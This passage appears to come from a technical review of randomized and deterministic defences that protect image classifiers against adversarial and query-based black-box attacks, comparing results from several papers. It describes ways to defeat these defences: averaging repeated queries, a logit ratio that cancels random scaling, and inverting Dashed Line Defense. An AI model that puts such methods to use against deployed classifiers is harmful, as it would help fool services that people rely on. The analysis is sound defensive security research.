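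Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.7 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.5 points against the ResNet-50 examples, so much of its apparent benefit may come from making the network harder to attack through its gradients. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) reports a similar effect in networks whose neurons communicate by pulses, attributing part of their measured robustness to gradients so steep that they make attacks less effective. The two designs differ too much for this to establish the cause in the newer one.

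The most direct evidence on the role of noise comes from an exploratory run in the appendix, where a version trained and tested without randomness had 76.81% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the main result. Its training settings differed slightly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. But if a design without random draws does as well, the score can be explained without misdirected attacks, averaging over draws, or noise in training. The remaining explanations are the oscillators and the pretraining, or a weakness in the attacks unrelated to randomness.

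The design is also sensitive to its settings. Letting each arrow point in four dimensions instead of two raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to 92.06% and lowered accuracy under attack to 0.03%. The developers suggest that the extra dimensions let an attack escape the neighbours' pull. Two of the exploratory runs with two-dimensional arrows have identical listed settings, yet one scored 75.85% under attack and the other 30.13%. Five separately trained copies of the main network differed far less, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. (The paper gives the length of their pretraining as 400 epochs in some places and 700 in another.)

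All these figures come from the developers, who have released their code. The network without randomness would be the easiest for others to check, because it could be tested directly with standard AutoAttack and submitted to RobustBench. Standard AutoAttack includes Square Attack and targeted attacks, which try each wrong class in turn. AutoAttack for random models contains only two gradient attacks, neither of them targeted.

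## How noise fares against attackers who can only query

An attacker without the weights cannot compute a gradient and has to infer from the network's outputs which way to change the input. Noise hinders this attacker more than one who has the weights. Even Gao and colleagues accept that it hinders attackers limited to a few queries. How much it hinders them depends on how many extra queries they need to overcome it.

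### Finding a direction from scores

A score-based attack uses the probabilities or logits that the network returns. The attacker combines them into one number $f(x)$, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, and tries to push it below zero. Some attacks, such as NES (natural evolution strategies), estimate the gradient by comparing the answers for two nearby pictures:

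$$g=\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

Here $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is the step size. Averaging $g$ over several directions gives a rough estimate of the gradient. Random-search attacks such as Square Attack only check whether a change lowers $f$.

Both kinds rely on a small difference between two answers. Suppose a step lowers the score by 0.01 and each answer carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference then has a random error of about 0.07, and its sign is right only 56% of the time. If the attacker submits each picture $n$ times and averages the answers, the error shrinks to $0.05\sqrt{2/n}$. Bringing it down to 0.01 takes 50 repeats at each point, or 100 queries where two would have been enough without noise. Even then, about one comparison in six has the wrong sign. (An attack can tolerate some wrong signs, because the errors partly cancel over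 many steps.)

The attacker can also take larger steps, which change the score more. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analyse a defence that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\nu$ to every submitted picture. They derive an upper bound on the queries an attack needs, which grows with $(\nu/\mu+0.71)^2$, where $\mu$ is the size of the attacker's step. Noise as large as the step raises this bound almost sixfold compared with no noise, and noise twice as large raises it about fifteenfold. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object that an upper bound doesn't prove that an attack needs so many queries.

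The experiments support the importance of the ratio. When noise and step were both 0.01, NES almost never failed. But larger steps give a less accurate estimate of the slope near the picture. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

### Noise on the input, the features and the output

Noise too small to matter against a white-box attack can still hide such differences, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) describes adding it to an existing network with one line of code. With a standard deviation of 0.01, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.34% to 90.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.13% to 75.47% on ImageNet. Doubling the noise lowered accuracy to 87.56% and 73.91%. Qin and colleagues fine-tune the network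 on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise. They report that input noise raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network under Square Attack by up to 23.1%.

Two later defences move the noise to the logits (Aithal and Li, 2022) or to the features just before the last layer (Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compared all three positions with its own method, which multiplies the logits by a random number. The attacker had 10,000 queries per picture and could change each colour value by up to 12.75/255. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, without any averaging, on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

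| Defence | Accuracy lost, in points (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | NES, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, ImageNet | NES, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 89.8% | 96.3% | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.4 / 2.1 | 79.0% | 88.4% | 75.5% | 83.8% |
| Output noise | 0.4 / 2.2 | 66.2% | 87.4% | 87.8% | 78.4% |
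| Feature noise | 0.6 / 0.2 | 70.9% | 84.9% | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 / 0 | 43.1% | 73.0% | 48.5% | 56.9% |

Most pictures are still vulnerable with any of the three kinds of noise, and no position for the noise is best in every case. Output noise did well on the ResNet-18, but Square Attack succeeded on 95.5% of pictures when the same noise was added to VGG-16, an older design. A fixed amount of noise probably hides less when a network's logits are large.

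The type of change matters more. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the limit to 25.5/255 on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded against every kind of noise on at least 88% of pictures for VGG-16 and at least 96% for the ResNet-18. On the ResNet-18, an attack that replaces just ten pixels succeeded 98.4% of the time against input noise of 0.01, compared with 99.1% without a defence. This fits the analysis by Qin and colleagues, because replacing a pixel is a large step. But under an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, noise cut Square Attack's success on the ResNet-18 from 97.8% to between 26% and 35%.

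### Averaging the answers

Byun and colleagues doubt that averaging noisy scores would help an attacker much, because it takes many queries and the average can differ from the score without noise. Their example is the function $x^\top x$, whose average rises by $d\sigma^2$ when noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to each of $d$ inputs. For an ImageNet picture and $\sigma = 0.01$, the rise is about 15. But it is the same for every $x$, so it cancels when the attacker compares two pictures. The attacker also doesn't need the noise-free score, because the target is the noisy network and the average describes how that network behaves.

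Dashtbani and colleagues tested a version of Square Attack that averages several answers at each step, again on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Answers averaged per step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% |
| Output noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
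| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

With up to ten answers per step, attacks reportedly have almost 80% success against input noise and 70% against output and feature noise. With 25 answers per step, input noise of 0.01 gives almost no protection. Attacks against this noise succeed less often with 50 or 100 answers per step, presumably because the limit of 10,000 queries then allows too few steps.

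The first column looks too low, because another table in the same paper gives 76.1% for input noise of 0.01 with 1,000 queries and no averaging. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.5% in a similar test. A little averaging may therefore help less than the first column suggests. The 97.0% is still clearly higher than the 86% to 90% that Square Attack reached with 10,000 queries and no averaging.

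### Random scaling

Random logit scaling multiplies all the logits by one positive number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the ratio between any two probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

With two classes at 80% and 20%, the higher probability becomes 67% for $m=0.5$, 94% for $m=2$ and 99.9999% for $m=10$. If $m$ ranges from 0.5 to 1,000, about 99% of draws are above 10. Most answers then contain little more than a label, so the method works largely by hiding the scores. This may explain why Square Attack on ImageNet either failed or succeeded almost immediately, with successes taking an average of 14 queries out of 10,000 allowed.

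An attacker may not need to average here. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the network returns the scaled logits. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three largest, the attacker can compute

$$\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}$$

and $m$ cancels. For logits of 6, 4 and 1 the result is 0.4 whatever $m$ is, and it falls to zero at the decision boundary. AutoAttack already includes a loss that rescaling doesn't affect. The same trick works on the logarithms of probabilities if the service returns enough digits. Neither Dashtbani and colleagues nor Javeri and colleagues report trying it, so the method's lead over the other defences in both tables may not last.

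### Distortions that are the same every time

Fu and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues both distort the score deterministically instead of adding random noise. They argue that an attacker can average away random errors, but a deterministic distortion gives the same wrong answer however often the attacker repeats a query. That is true, but a fixed distortion has a pattern that an attacker can exploit. An earlier defence of this kind, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, makes the score rise over some intervals where it should fall. Fu and colleagues beat it by reversing the search direction whenever progress stalled, which lowered one ImageNet network's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues used the same idea on CIFAR-10 and raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

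Dashed Line Defense, the method of Fu and colleagues, divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6. Within each interval, a true margin falls on either a rising or a falling line, depending on which of many narrow bands it is in. A true margin of 4 appears as 4.6 on the rising line or 0.6 on the falling one, and a true margin of 3 appears as 3.9 or 0.9. If an attacker sees 0.6 and then lowers the true margin from 4 to 3, the margin they see rises to either 3.9 or 0.9, so they reject the improvement.

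In tests on ImageNet using Square Attack with 2,500 queries, a WideResNet-50 kept 60.9% accuracy with Dashed Line Defense and 46.4% with input noise of 0.01, in the worst case for each defence. The tests didn't include an attack that averages out the input noise, so the 46.4% is probably too high. The 60.9% is also doubtful because it comes from a generally weak attack, a version of Square Attack that sometimes accepts worse images. This version left even the undefended network at 58.1% accuracy, whereas the ordinary attack reduced it to 1.6%.

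A better attack seems possible, because the distortion is reversible. In the first interval, the falling line covers only displayed margins below 1.8 and the rising line only those above. An attacker who knows the constants can therefore work out that a displayed margin of 0.6 comes from a true margin of $(1.8-0.6)/0.3=4$. Fu and colleagues did consider repeated queries against a random version of their defence, which picks one of the two lines by chance each time. The attacker repeats a query until both values appear. Fu and colleagues put the expected number of queries at five, but for two equally likely values it is three, as with tossing a coin until both sides have come up.

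Javeri and colleagues choose the returned probabilities so that an attacker infers a slope pointing away from the true one, without changing the predicted class. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded against this defence 30.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% for random logit scaling, 64.1% for output noise and 80.5% for input noise. They tested averaging only on the deterministic defences and random logit scaling, using a vision transformer for ImageNet. Averaging ten answers per step gave 36.2% success against random scaling and 24.0% against their own method. Their method is deterministic, however, so all ten answers are the same and nine of the queries are wasted. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against their method on that network, about two points below the averaged attack's rate against random scaling.

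In all three 2026 papers, the researchers' own method outperforms its rivals, and two of the papers share an author. The finding that averaging weakens plain noise as a defense is more reliable, since it agrees with the arithmetic. The ranking of the newer methods needs tests by researchers who haven't proposed one of them.

### What the extra queries cost

Noise makes these attacks take more queries. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, a successful Square Attack took 115 queries on average. With input noise of 0.01 and 25 answers averaged per step, it took 1,264, or eleven times as many. Whether that deters attackers depends on the service's price and query limit. At a tenth of a cent per query, the cost of fooling the network on one picture would rise from about 12 cents to $1.26, which would stop almost nobody. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the time needed would rise from just over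 one day to nearly 13.

Averaging also makes the attack easier to notice, because the attacker sends the same picture repeatedly. Several detection methods search a user's query history for similar pictures. An attacker can alter each copy slightly or spread the queries out, and Qin and colleagues point out that the defender then has to store and compare a very long history.

Attackers can also ignore the scores and search for the decision boundary using only the predicted class. These label-only attacks usually need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks may need only dozens. Random logit scaling and the two deterministic defences leave the label unchanged, so they don't interfere with label-only attacks. Input noise does interfere with them, because it can flip the label of an image close to the boundary.

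Adding noise can also make the network's probabilities less reliable for honest users. Dashtbani and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. It rose from 2.7% to 4.5% with the wide range of random scaling, and by about as much with input noise of 0.02. Output and feature noise hardly changed it. Here the designer adds noise to make the scores less informative, which is the opposite of using it to represent uncertainty.

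A transferred attack needs only one query. The attacker makes the adversarial example using another network's exact gradients, so there is no small difference for the noise to hide. The noise is also unlikely to undo the change. Input noise of 0.01 typically moves a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.01 along any one direction, whereas changing every colour value by 0.05 moves it by about 2.8 in total. The main obstacle is that examples made for one network often fail on another, with or without noise, and Byun and colleagues note that transferred attacks usually succeed less often for this reason. None of the three 2026 papers tests transferred examples, but such examples can work on random networks, as the ResNet-50 examples did on the oscillating network.
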